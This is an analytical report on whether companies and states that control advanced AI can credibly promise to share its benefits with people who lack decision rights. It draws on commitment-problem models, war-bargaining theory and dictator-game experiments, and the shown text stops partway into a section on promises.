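# The credibility of promises to share AI's benefits with people who have no say over AI

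## What is promised, to whom, and who decides

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public good. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The plan gives those people no vote in the company and no say over the AI it builds.

Under many proposals for advanced AI, a few companies or states would make the decisions and everyone else would get part of the gains. Before people can judge whether that trade is fair, they need to know whether they can rely on benefits offered in place of a say. A company that broke such a promise today would face courts, customers and a government much stronger than itself. If advanced AI makes the people who control it rich or strong enough, they may be able to break their promises without consequences.

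In this report, the *holder* is the company, state or group that controls advanced AI and makes the promise. The *recipient* is the person, group or state that the promise is made to, and has no part in the holder's decisions. *Benefit-sharing* means giving others access to advanced AI, or money, goods or technology that come from it, without giving them a say over the AI. Having a say means holding *decision rights*, which are formal powers over how a holder builds or uses AI, such as a vote, a veto or the power to appoint directors.

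Company law can separate money from decision rights very cleanly. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes a class of Anthropic shares that entitles its owners to profits on the same terms as ordinary shareholders but leaves them out of general votes. Amazon, with roughly 15% of the company, and Google, with 13%, hold shares of this class. Anthropic's seven co-founders have the reverse, a single share with no claim on profits and 50.1% of the general vote. (Even that vote does not settle everything. A separate trust appoints four of the seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains.)

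Owners without a vote can still have leverage, though. Several of Anthropic's non-voting owners are also its suppliers, and Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as rights over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Such a supplier is an *external check*, meaning any outside body or force that can make a holder worse off for breaking its word. Courts and tax authorities are more familiar examples. A laid-off worker who might someday get a payment from a company's fund has no such contract and has to hope that some other check works.

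A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe, because its maker will still want to keep it, or be unable to break it, when it falls due. Much of the difficulty is that the maker can be sincere on the day of the announcement and still face a different choice later, when paying has become expensive and breaking the promise has few consequences. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said of Anthropic's public mission that the real test comes if and when the public benefit gets costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

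### Benefits and power

Michel Justen, who wrote in 2024 about what the US government might offer other countries, divides such offers by what they do to the balance of power. Benefit-sharing, in his sense, leaves the balance between giver and recipient about where it was. *Power-sharing* strengthens the recipient enough to change it. His examples of power-sharing include offensive military technology, a veto over major decisions about AI, and the weights of a leading model. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whoever has a copy, and the computers to run it, can use the system without asking.)

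Justen calls this distinction important but fuzzy, because it depends on how much a gift changes, which the type of gift does not settle. Money is the standard example of a mere benefit, but Justen thinks even money starts to look like power-sharing if one government gives another a very lucrative income that it cannot take back. That seems right, because a state can spend the income on chips or on an army. Similarly, a seat at the table is power if it brings real influence over which systems the holder builds, but probably isn't if it only brings an invitation to a working group on ethics.

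It is hard to provide dependable benefits without shifting the balance of power. Money is dependable largely because the giver cannot take it back, which is also part of the reason it gives recipients power. A small sum, such as a hundred dollars in cash, can be irrevocable without shifting power. But when the sums are large enough for people or countries to live on, a giver that wants to stay fully in control has a reason to prefer benefits it can withdraw.

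The recipient may expect the promise to be broken. Justen imagines the United States asking China to stop developing extremely advanced AI in return for benefits. China might worry that the United States would later break the deal, keep the technology to itself, and leave China with little in return for a very large concession. Justen sees this as a reason to keep power-sharing available for the largest bargains, even if those with power are reluctant to give it up.

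### What the holder can take back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), groups what a holder could share by stage of production. A holder can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data and trained people, access to the finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Because Justen's list is for governments, it also includes security: protection in a war, help against terrorism, or defensive technology such as better warning of a missile attack.

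Whether people can rely on a promised benefit depends more on whether the holder can withdraw it after giving it, and whether the recipient can tell that it has arrived, than on the stage of production. Justen raises both points and holds that a promise needs more credibility when the benefit is easy to revoke or hard to see.

A recipient can count cash, and the holder cannot easily take it back once it is paid. But most proposals promise future payments. The holder can stop paying a monthly income from AI profits at any time, so a country that has closed its own AI programme in exchange for that income is relying on money it has not yet received. A smaller problem is that if the income is a percentage of profits, the recipient needs honest accounts to know whether it was paid in full.

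Shares improve on this, because one transfer gives the recipient a claim on many years of profit. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk pledged to give every child in the United States one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026) put the value of the pledge at about $10.66 billion, based on about 73 million children and a share price of $146. By late November the offer was two shares per child, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Pledges Two SpaceX Shares For Every American Child* (2026). A share in a child's own account would be easy to see and hard to take back, since it would be the child's property. But the people who run the company would still influence what the share is worth, because they decide whether to pay dividends and whether to issue more stock. The child also has to get the share first,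 and in October Musk gave no details of how that would happen. Anthropic's fund has a different gap, because Anthropic owns the fund outright and shares moved into it do not yet belong to any recipient.

Access to a model over the internet is much weaker. The model runs on the holder's computers, and the holder can cut the connection at any time, which makes this the clearest example of a *revocable benefit*. Holders already choose whom to serve. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all closed to users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria.

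With model access, it is hard to tell whether the promised benefit has arrived. A recipient will notice if access stops, but may not notice if it gets worse. Justen lists several ways a holder can restrict access, such as offering a model one to three generations behind its best, limiting the speed or the number of copies, filtering the answers, or disclosing little about how the model relates to its other systems. He means these as ways to share AI without spreading dangerous abilities, and they would work for that purpose, but they would also let a holder deliver less than the recipient believes it is getting. Giving the recipient a copy of the weights avoids most of this problem, since the recipient can test the model and the holder cannot recall it. But the copy goes out of date, and if the model is a leading one, Justen would count the gift as power-sharing.

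A security guarantee is the hardest promise to rely on. A powerful state that promises to defend a weaker one may sign a treaty or station troops, but the weaker state learns whether it will be defended only when it is attacked. Justen's example is a place under the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to treat an attack on an ally as grounds for using American nuclear weapons. A holder can withdraw that guarantee without telling anyone, by deciding not to act. Promises to refrain from something are also hard to verify. If a holder promises not to spy on a country with its AI, the country cannot easily tell restraint from spying it has failed to detect. Equipment is more reliable. The recipient can see a warning system on its own soil, though the system may still need the holder's software to work.

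### Why a holder would share at all

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for sharing AI's benefits internationally. (They use the term broadly, for any effort to speed up access to those benefits, including efforts that would give poorer countries more influence over AI.)

One motive for sharing AI's benefits is inclusive economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the world is on track to meet only 17% of the United Nations' development targets for 2030. Advanced AI could help, but it may be late to reach countries with few computers and poor internet connections. It could also move income from workers to the owners of AI, both within and between countries, though transfers could make up for some of that.

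Another is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. The worry is that most countries will come to depend on foreign AI for important functions while having little influence over it.

The remaining motive is geopolitical. A leading AI state might share benefits to persuade others to adopt its safety standards, or to give a rival less reason to race. It might also want allies in its competition with another power, or stronger joint defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

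Dennis and colleagues describe the first two motives as altruistic and the third as strategic. They don't rank the motives by how long a promise would last, but the motives seem to differ on this. A strategic holder shares benefits to get something it needs, so its reason to share fades once it no longer needs it. For instance, a holder that shares to keep a rival from racing has little reason to continue once it has won the race. Altruism doesn't end when a need is met, but it depends on who is in charge.

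When the goal of sharing benefits is self-determination, a revocable benefit can defeat it. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could renege, and that a country which had planned around the benefits might then be more vulnerable and dependent than before. So an unreliable offer can be worse than no offer, at least for a recipient that believes it. Conditions can do similar damage, for example if the recipient has to promise not to develop competing models. Money does not necessarily solve the problem. In a shorter post under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis observe that a share of the proceeds gives recipients the most flexibility but may do nothing for their wish to take part in developing AI.

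### Why not share the decisions instead?

Someone who isn't greedy can still have serious reasons to prefer sharing benefits over sharing decisions. Decisions about a dangerous system may have to be quick, and a developer that needs the consent of many governments could be slow to release a useful model or shut down a harmful one. The weights also need to be kept secret, because anyone who copied them could run the system, and each additional party with access is another place they could be stolen from. A project with a comfortable lead can pause to test its systems for safety, whereas several closely matched projects may each feel they cannot. Individual recipients would also gain much more from money than from one vote among billions. Some of these reasons also count against sharing certain benefits. Sharing a technology can narrow the gap between states, and Dennis and colleagues cite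 models in which a narrower gap tempts a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Many of the intended recipients want a say over AI. Developing countries called for a greater role in shaping its rules at the United Nations in September 2026 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Two months earlier, the UN Secretary-General had argued that all of humanity should shape the technology, not a handful of powers (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think "sharing" may be a name for dependency. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, despite international agreements.

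Wiaterek and Snoeij's example does not refute the case for having few decision-makers, since speed and secrecy would still matter. But that case assumes that the benefits arrive. A country that accepted payments instead of a veto can't threaten to use a veto if the payments stop, so it has to find some other means of pressure.

### Who promises whom

The available means of pressure depend on who is promising what to whom. A company that makes a promise to the public is normally subject to a state with courts, regulators and the power to tax. For example, according to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gave a safety committee within the company's nonprofit the authority to halt the release of a model.

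A state that makes a promise to its own citizens also runs the courts and the police, so citizens have to rely on judges who will rule against their own government, on elections, or on the state's need for their work and taxes. No higher authority can reliably compel one state to pay what it promised another. A recipient that isn't paid can turn to trade, allies or force, if it has them. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect inequality within countries to get more attention than inequality between them, because the incentives to deal with domestic inequality are stronger.

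Actual promises often don't fit just one of these relations. Justen points out that the gains from AI may go mostly to companies, in which case the US government would have little to offer abroad beyond what it collects in tax. The government could then meet its obligations to other countries only if companies met their obligations to it. A company can also make promises to people whose governments have no authority over it. If an American company promises money to a family in Lagos, the family depends on the company and, if the company breaks its promise, on American courts and a Congress the family has no part in electing.

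## Why a promise weakens as its maker gains power

Suppose a young company promises the public a tenth of whatever its AI earns, partly to calm regulators and persuade a town to accept a data centre. Ten years later, the data centre is running, the regulators have turned to other issues, and a tenth of the company's AI earnings is a very large sum.

This is a *commitment problem*, in which someone benefits from making a promise today but may not benefit from keeping it later. The recipients can often foresee this, so they may refuse to give anything up in return for the promise.

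### When a holder would pay

A simple repeated game gives a rule for when the holder keeps its word. Each year the holder earns an income Y and owes a share s of it, or sY. If it pays, it also gains G, the value it places on keeping its word, such as from helping people or being honest. If it stops paying, it stops for good, and from the next year onwards other people impose a loss L on it every year, such as a fine, a boycott or a trade sanction. The holder values a dollar next year at d dollars now, where d is less than 1.

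Compare each choice with owing nothing. A holder that always pays gets G − sY every year, which adds up to

(G − sY) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (G − sY) / (1 − d).

A holder that stops now saves the whole bill but suffers L from next year on, which adds up to

−L × (d + d² + …) = −dL / (1 − d).

Paying is at least as good as stopping when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition:

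sY ≤ dL + G.

Now take a holder with no goodwill at all (G = 0) that owes 10% of its income and has d = 0.9.

| Income (Y) | Bill (sY) | Yearly loss after a breach (L) | dL | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 18 | No |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 4.5 | No |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the holder becomes ten times richer and the checks on it become a quarter as strong. Either change alone would have been enough to make it stop paying. When income rises to 1,000 and L stays at 20, outsiders can hurt the holder as much as before, but it still stops paying because the payment it owes is now larger than the harm they can do.

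Some checks would grow in proportion to the holder's income. If a court could take 20% of that income each year, L would rise from 20 to 200 as income rose from 100 to 1,000, and the holder would pay in both cases. The loss from a boycott by the same customers wouldn't grow in proportion to income.

When L reaches zero, the condition becomes sY ≤ G. The discount factor d drops out, so a patient holder is no more reliable than an impatient one. With an income of 1,000, the holder pays only if keeping its word is worth at least 100 a year to it. Only evidence from outside the game can show whether people in that position value keeping their word that much.

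A *power shift* is a change in relative strength that lets someone break an earlier promise at little loss. Suppose everyone knows that one is coming, so that the top row of the table describes the next ten years and the bottom row describes every year after that. The holder then pays for nine years and stops in the tenth, because a breach is punished from the following year, when the punishment is small. If the recipients discount the future at the same rate, the full promise is worth about 414 to them today, but the part they can count on is worth only about 61. They would be unwise to give up anything worth more than 61 in exchange.

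In the game, the holder can't pay half or argue about what counts as income, and everyone notices a breach immediately. The game also leaves out who would impose L, and punishing a rich and powerful holder may be expensive. Most of these simplifications make the promise look safer than it would be.

### Why good intentions are not enough

One response to the problem is for the holder to limit its own future choices. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes the idea that power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. A general who burns the bridge behind the army makes the threat to stand and fight believable, because the army can no longer retreat. The same reasoning applies to promises, since a partner who cannot back out of a deal is worth dealing with. This is an informal insight about bargaining, and it assumes that the holder has a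 way to bind itself and that the other side can see it do so. In the game, a holder could bind itself by arranging in advance for L to be large, or by paying early.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government needs some way to bind itself. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not build flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

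Their other example, patents, is closer to benefit-sharing. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to get them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. A government that made the best choice at each moment would therefore refuse the patent, and inventors who expected this would not bother to invent.

Kydland and Prescott show that choosing the best policy at each moment usually does worse than following a suitable rule. Whoever decides later takes people's earlier choices as given, and so ignores that those choices depended on what people expected the later decision to be. The result assumes that people can at least partly predict future policy, and that today's policymakers cannot make their successors honour the plan. The policymaker in the model has a fixed aim that everyone shares, and need not be selfish, ignorant or short-sighted.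 Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where no interests conflict.

This matters for holders that want to do good. A holder might promise a country an income in return for closing its AI programme, and later sincerely conclude that the money would save more lives elsewhere. The country would then lose its income, just as it would if the holder were greedy. So general benevolence does not count towards G, and the holder has to care about keeping this promise to these people.

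### Power shifts and war

Political scientists have studied the commitment problem most closely in research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the losses of war. One of his answers is that the balance of power between them may shift.

To put numbers on his model, suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 90%. The declining state would lose 0.5 by fighting, whether or not it won, and d is again 0.9, so the whole territory is worth 10 over time. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus 0.5, or 4.5. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it is the whole territory for this year. From next year the rising state will demand 95% of the territory,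 and the declining state will accept the remaining 5% because fighting at those odds would be no better, so waiting is worth about 1.45. Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but the rising state would have no reason to stick to it next year.

In this model, neither state misjudges the other's strength, and neither state's motives change. The model assumes only that no authority stands above the two states and that the shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than because it expects an invasion. Fearon is cautious about how much history this explains. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power made them more willing to risk a war in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

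Fearon also explains why repeated interaction, which usually helps people cooperate, can fail to do so. In his example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet every day for years doesn't deter them, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Similarly, the loss L in the benefit-sharing game exists only if someone is left who can impose it.

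Another of his cases resembles an AI bargain quite closely. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A country that closes its AI programme in return for an income gives up a source of strength, as Finland would have done by handing over the islands.

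Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. His model has four ingredients:

- The two sides cannot bind themselves to future divisions of what they are sharing.
- Either side can use force to lock in a share.
- Force destroys some of the total.
- The balance of power changes over time.

Bargaining then breaks down if power shifts from one round to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could have won by force. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the total and both sides are very patient, they fight when the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than 25 percentage points in one round.

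A rise of the same size spread over ten rounds would not meet that condition, so the speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. A holder whose advantage arrives within a year may be unable to offer enough beforehand, because most of what it can offer lies in the future, when its promises will be worth little. If the advantage grows over decades instead, the holder can keep making payments that are worth waiting for.

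### Nobody above the ruler

War between states can be a guide to a government's promises inside its own country, because the state runs the courts that would enforce them. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if property rights are clear and bargaining is easy, people will bargain their way to an efficient result, whoever owns what at the start. In politics, this would mean that it hardly matters who rules, because a ruler could always adopt the best policies and take a cut of the gains. Acemoglu objects that such a deal needs a contract, and the state enforces contracts, so nobody can hold the people who control the state to their side of it.

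In his model, citizens can work openly, where the ruler can seize everything they produce, or use a less productive method that the ruler cannot tax. If the ruler could sign an enforceable contract, it would set a limited tax and the citizens would work openly. Without a contract, and with no punishment for past behaviour, the ruler takes everything it can. The citizens therefore use the less productive method, and the ruler is left with only its income from natural resources, although both could have been better off with a contract.

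Repeated dealings can save the bargain if the ruler is patient enough and the citizens' hidden method is poor enough, but they work less well if the ruler might lose power. The same is true of a holder, at least if its leaders stop caring about losses once they are out of power. In the top row of the table, leaders with an even chance of losing control each year would value the future loss at 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9, which is less than the bill of 10, so they would stop paying.

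Promises made to the powerful in return for giving up power also have a commitment problem. A ruler might be willing to step down in return for a pension, but couldn't make the citizens pay it afterwards. Anyone who considered trading control of AI for a guaranteed income would have the same worry.

Acemoglu's case is probably more hopeful than that of advanced AI in one respect, because his ruler loses something when the citizens stop working openly. A holder whose AI systems do most of the work is more like a ruler with enormous oil fields, whose income continues whatever the citizens do. Citizens could threaten to stop cooperating, but such a holder would lose little if they did, and the amount it had promised to share would still grow with its income.

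Laboratory experiments give the basic logic some support. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas had people play bargaining games and found that groups did better when the rules gave them more ways to commit, even when committing meant redistributing political power. The players responded to commitment much as the theory predicts, though a laboratory can't reproduce the temptations of running a country.

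### When the holder's aims change

The models so far mostly keep the holder's wishes fixed. In real life, a company gets a new chief executive, a country elects a new president, or the same people come to want different things. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, treat this *change of aims* as a separate problem from the power shift. They study a different promise, an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of rival states, but their reasoning applies here too.

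In the repeated game, a change of aims lowers G. Suppose only goodwill keeps the payments going, and each year it has a 5% chance of giving way to indifference. The promise has about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. This risk hardly matters while outside checks are strong, because an indifferent successor would pay anyway, but it becomes decisive after a power shift removes those checks.

Patell and Guest give a formula for how much doubt a rival can tolerate. If a conflict now would do harm c, an attack later would do harm V, and the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is p, the rival holds back only if the expected harm pV is no more than c, or p ≤ c/V. For example, if an attack would do ten times as much harm as a conflict now, any chance above 10% is too much. People who are waiting for payments have less to lose than a state that fears for its survival, so they can probably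 tolerate more doubt.

They can't easily reduce that doubt by watching how the holder behaves today. Patell and Guest observe that an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong, so it has a strong reason to act restrained. Even an honest record may not predict later behavior well, because nobody in government has ever held that much power. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect a state's preferences to become more aggressive as it nears dominance.

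### Would AI remove the checks?

The argument for distrust depends on some writers' forecast that a state with a large lead in AI could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that any state could gain such an advantage. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. These doubts are about whether an enemy's weapons would survive, so they do not depend on AI progress being slow.

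But a holder could break a promise to share benefits long before it reached that kind of supremacy. In the worked example, the holder stops paying once L falls from 20 to about 11, or once its income roughly doubles while L stays at 20. Nuclear weapons may deter conquest without protecting payments, since no government is likely to start a nuclear war over a missed payment. A state could also stop needing its citizens' work and taxes without winning any contest with another state. So someone can doubt that AI will ever bring a decisive strategic advantage and still think that many benefit-sharing promises would fail.

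The credibility of a company's promise depends mainly on whether its own government remains willing and able to enforce it. The government might not be willing if the company became so important that ministers preferred not to challenge it. Patell and Guest mention that the US government may develop closer ties with AI companies, and that in 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. That sum is small for such companies, but a government that depends on a company for its defence may be a less reliable judge of what the company owes to others.

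The checks are also unlikely to vanish entirely. Patell and Guest expect that a dominant state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than as an admired and prosperous leader, though they don't think this would be enough of a check on its own. The same seems true of promises to share benefits. Missing a payment would damage the promiser's reputation, but there is no reason to expect that damage to grow as fast as the amount owed.

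**A temporary lead.** A holder that expects others to catch up has to think about how they will treat it when they do. Suppose the holder in the top row could break its promise today, go unpunished for some years, and then start losing the full 20 a year. Paying forever costs it 100 in today's money. If the losses begin six years from now, they cost about 106, so it should pay. If they begin seven years from now, they cost about 96, so it should stop. This assumes that its income stays at 100 and that people punish an old breach as harshly as a new one. With a steady income of 1,000, the same losses would not be enough to make paying worthwhile, even if they began next year.

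Patell and Guest see a temporary lead as good news, because a promise then has to hold only until the situation changes. But the holder could use its lead to make sure nobody catches up, which is the gunslingers' problem again. Whether it would do so is probably the most important disagreement between people who would trust a holder with a short lead and people who would not.

**Several holders.** If a few companies or states have comparable AI, recipients can take their business, land or diplomatic support to a competitor, which raises L for a holder that breaks its word. Rivals might also punish each other's breaches. But competition also raises the cost of generosity, since money that goes to recipients can't go into the next model. And a holder that might lose its position next year cares less about its reputation, as Acemoglu's replaceable ruler does. Competition helps most when recipients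 can withhold something the holders want, so people who have nothing that any holder needs gain little from it.

### Who loses when nobody believes the promise

Disbelief hurts the recipients, who turn down or undervalue an offer that might have made them much better off. It can also hurt the party making the promise. In Acemoglu's model, the ruler ends up poorer because the citizens expect it to take everything. A leading AI state that can't make its offer believable may not get what it wanted in return, such as a rival's agreement to stop racing or to follow its safety standards.

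An expected shift in power may also provoke resistance while resistance is still possible. In Powell's account, the side that is strong today uses its strength because it expects to lose it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of an attack before any state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Milder responses seem much more likely. A country might refuse to close its AI programme, or it might withhold the minerals that chipmakers need. Voters might demand high taxes on AI companies now instead of waiting for a share of profits later.

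A power holder whose promises are not believed has a selfish reason to limit its own power. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by transferring away some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", under which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. Acemoglu and James Robinson have similarly explained the spread of the vote as a way for rich elites to make promises of future redistribution believable.

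However, the incentive applies only to promises made to people who can refuse or resist. A rival with its own AI programme or a country with a crucial factory can harm the holder if it doesn't believe the promise. The family in Lagos has nothing to withhold from the American company that promised it money. The company loses nothing if the family doesn't believe it, so it has no selfish reason to make the promise stronger.

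## What holders of power give when nothing compels them

The family in Lagos might get its money even if nothing compels anyone to pay. People give to strangers every day without a contract or a threat, and a holder of power that grows enormously rich from AI could keep its promises with a small share of its wealth. If goodwill were strong enough, recipients could rely on a promise even without external checks.

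### The argument from abundance

The optimistic case starts from the possibility that generosity will become cheap. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects that the world will produce about $126 trillion of goods and services in 2026. If the economy were ten times as large, 1% of its annual output would be about $12.6 trillion. The world has about 8.2 billion people, according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), so each person would get about $1,540 a year.

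A family of five would get $7,700. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $18,000, which is more than the world's average output per person today. Everyone else would still have the other 99% of a far larger economy. These figures use market exchange rates. Using the IMF's other measure, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, the payment comes to about $2,700 per person.

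The sum depends on growth that may take a long time. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about 75 years. To get there in ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 26% a year. A holder that controlled a fifth of the world economy would need to give up 5% of its income to fund the whole 1% alone.

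Even 5% may sound easy for someone with more money than they can use. Many human wants have limits, since people can eat only so many dinners and sleep in one bed at a time. An extra dollar should therefore matter less to a holder as it gets richer. The repeated game measured everything in money, which made a growing bill look harder to pay. If the holder cares less about each dollar, the bill may not feel any larger.

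Whether this works depends on what the holder wants the money for and how it worded the promise. The table compares three holders whose income Y rises from 1 to 10. It shows the drop in each holder's own well-being W, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What income is worth to the holder | Cost of giving 1% when Y = 1 | Cost of giving 1% when Y = 10 | Cost of giving a fixed 0.01 when Y = 10 |
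|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar matters equally (W = Y) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Every doubling matters equally (W = log Y) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Well-being approaches a ceiling (W = −1/Y) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

As the holder in the middle row gets richer, each dollar matters less to them, but a 1% share gets no easier to give. A percentage gets easier to give only if each dollar loses value to the holder faster than that. A fixed sum gets easier to give for the holders in both of the lower two rows. So a promise that rests on goodwill alone is probably safer if it names an amount, such as $1,500 a year, rather than a share of profits. But with a fixed amount, the recipients fall further behind as the economy grows.

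Optimists can also point out that not every holder has to be generous. If many people owned the wealth from AI, someone who controlled 1% of it could fund the whole payment by giving that share away. And holders may have other reasons to pay. A founder may want to be remembered as the person who ended poverty, or may simply want to keep their word. Employees who joined a company because of its promise might refuse to stay if the company dropped it. Voters in the country that controls the AI might insist that their government pay what it owes.

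### A low price is not a reason to pay

A holder of power has almost no reason to break a promise to pay if the payment costs it almost nothing. But once nobody can punish the holder, it still needs some goodwill to pay even one dollar, as in the repeated game.

One percent of the world's current annual output would give every person in extreme poverty about $1,800 a year. The world has been able to afford this for years, yet hundreds of millions of people are still extremely poor. This is an imperfect guide to whether promises to share AI's benefits would be kept, because nobody promised poor people that money, and war and bad government can keep money from reaching them. But it suggests that a transfer can be affordable for a long time without anyone paying for it.

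Some goods would also stay scarce in a very rich world. AI might make food and medicine nearly free, but it can't add much land to the centre of London. Status would stay scarce because only one person can be the richest. Military strength matters relative to rivals, so a state that feels threatened may never have enough. A holder that wants these things is closer to the top row of the table, where giving up a 1% share becomes more painful as income grows.

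Resources for further growth may be the most important of these, because small gifts add up. If a holder gives away 1% of its wealth each year and puts the rest into expansion, after twenty years it will be about 18% smaller than a rival that earned the same returns and gave nothing. A holder in a close race for chips and energy would probably mind that, though one with no rivals might not.

### Dividing money with a stranger

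Economists use the *dictator game* to test how much people give when nothing compels them. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the decision. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred of these experiments, dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, and 36% gave nothing.

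Most people gave something, and on average they gave a much larger share than most proposals ask for. That looks encouraging for a promise of 1%.

In the *ultimatum game*, the recipient can refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money, and recipients refused 16.2% of the offers. The power to refuse therefore seems to raise offers by about 12 percentage points over games where the recipient can't refuse, though this is a rough comparison between different sets of experiments. Recipients also refused less often when there was more money to divide. A poor country might similarly find it hard to turn down a tiny share of an enormous sum, even if it found the split insulting.

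Neither game lets the dictator take what other people already have, as a very powerful holder could. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) added that option. At the University of Maryland, List gave each student in a pair $5 and gave the dictator another $5. Some dictators could only give from the extra money. Others could also take $1 from their partner, and others could take up to $5. In a final version, both players first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity and learned that they had earned their money.

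| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with money both players had earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take $1 from the other player halved the share of dictators who gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50. If gifts reflected only how much dictators cared about the other player, the option to take should not have stopped generous dictators from giving. List suggests that people look to the situation for clues about what is decent. Keeping everything looks selfish when it is the worst a dictator can do, but it starts to look respectable when the dictator could also take the other player's money.

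Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect from the option to take. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce that work, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in 2014 and found a significant effect, though they confirmed the rest of Engel's results. They traced the disagreement to how Engel had coded the experiments that allowed taking.

A holder of power that could seize land or impose whatever taxes it liked is more like List's later dictators than his first group. It might sincerely see itself as generous for leaving everyone's property alone, and feel no need to pay them anything. In the version with earned money, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, so they seem to have respected what their partner had worked for and also felt entitled to what they had earned themselves. Most founders of AI companies presumably think they earned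 their money too.

Other experimenters have found that recipients tend to end up with more when the dictator decides how much to take from them rather than how much to give them. People's dislike of taking seems to be stronger than their enjoyment of giving. If this holds outside the laboratory, recipients are safer holding assets now than being promised the same assets later.

List's results also weaken the hope that one generous holder would be enough. Suppose ten people each control a tenth of the wealth from AI, and each is as likely to give as a random player in the dictator game. If 36% of people give nothing, the chance that all ten give nothing is about 1 in 27,000. If 90% give nothing, as when List's dictators could take $5, the chance is about 35%. Powerful people who move in the same circles probably think more alike than random students, which would raise both chances.

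### Whether the promise itself matters

None of those dictators had promised anything. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested whether a promise makes a difference, using a game with two players, A and B. If A opts out, each gets $5. If A opts in, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate and take $10. When B cooperates, A has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing, so if A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or cooperated and A was unlucky.

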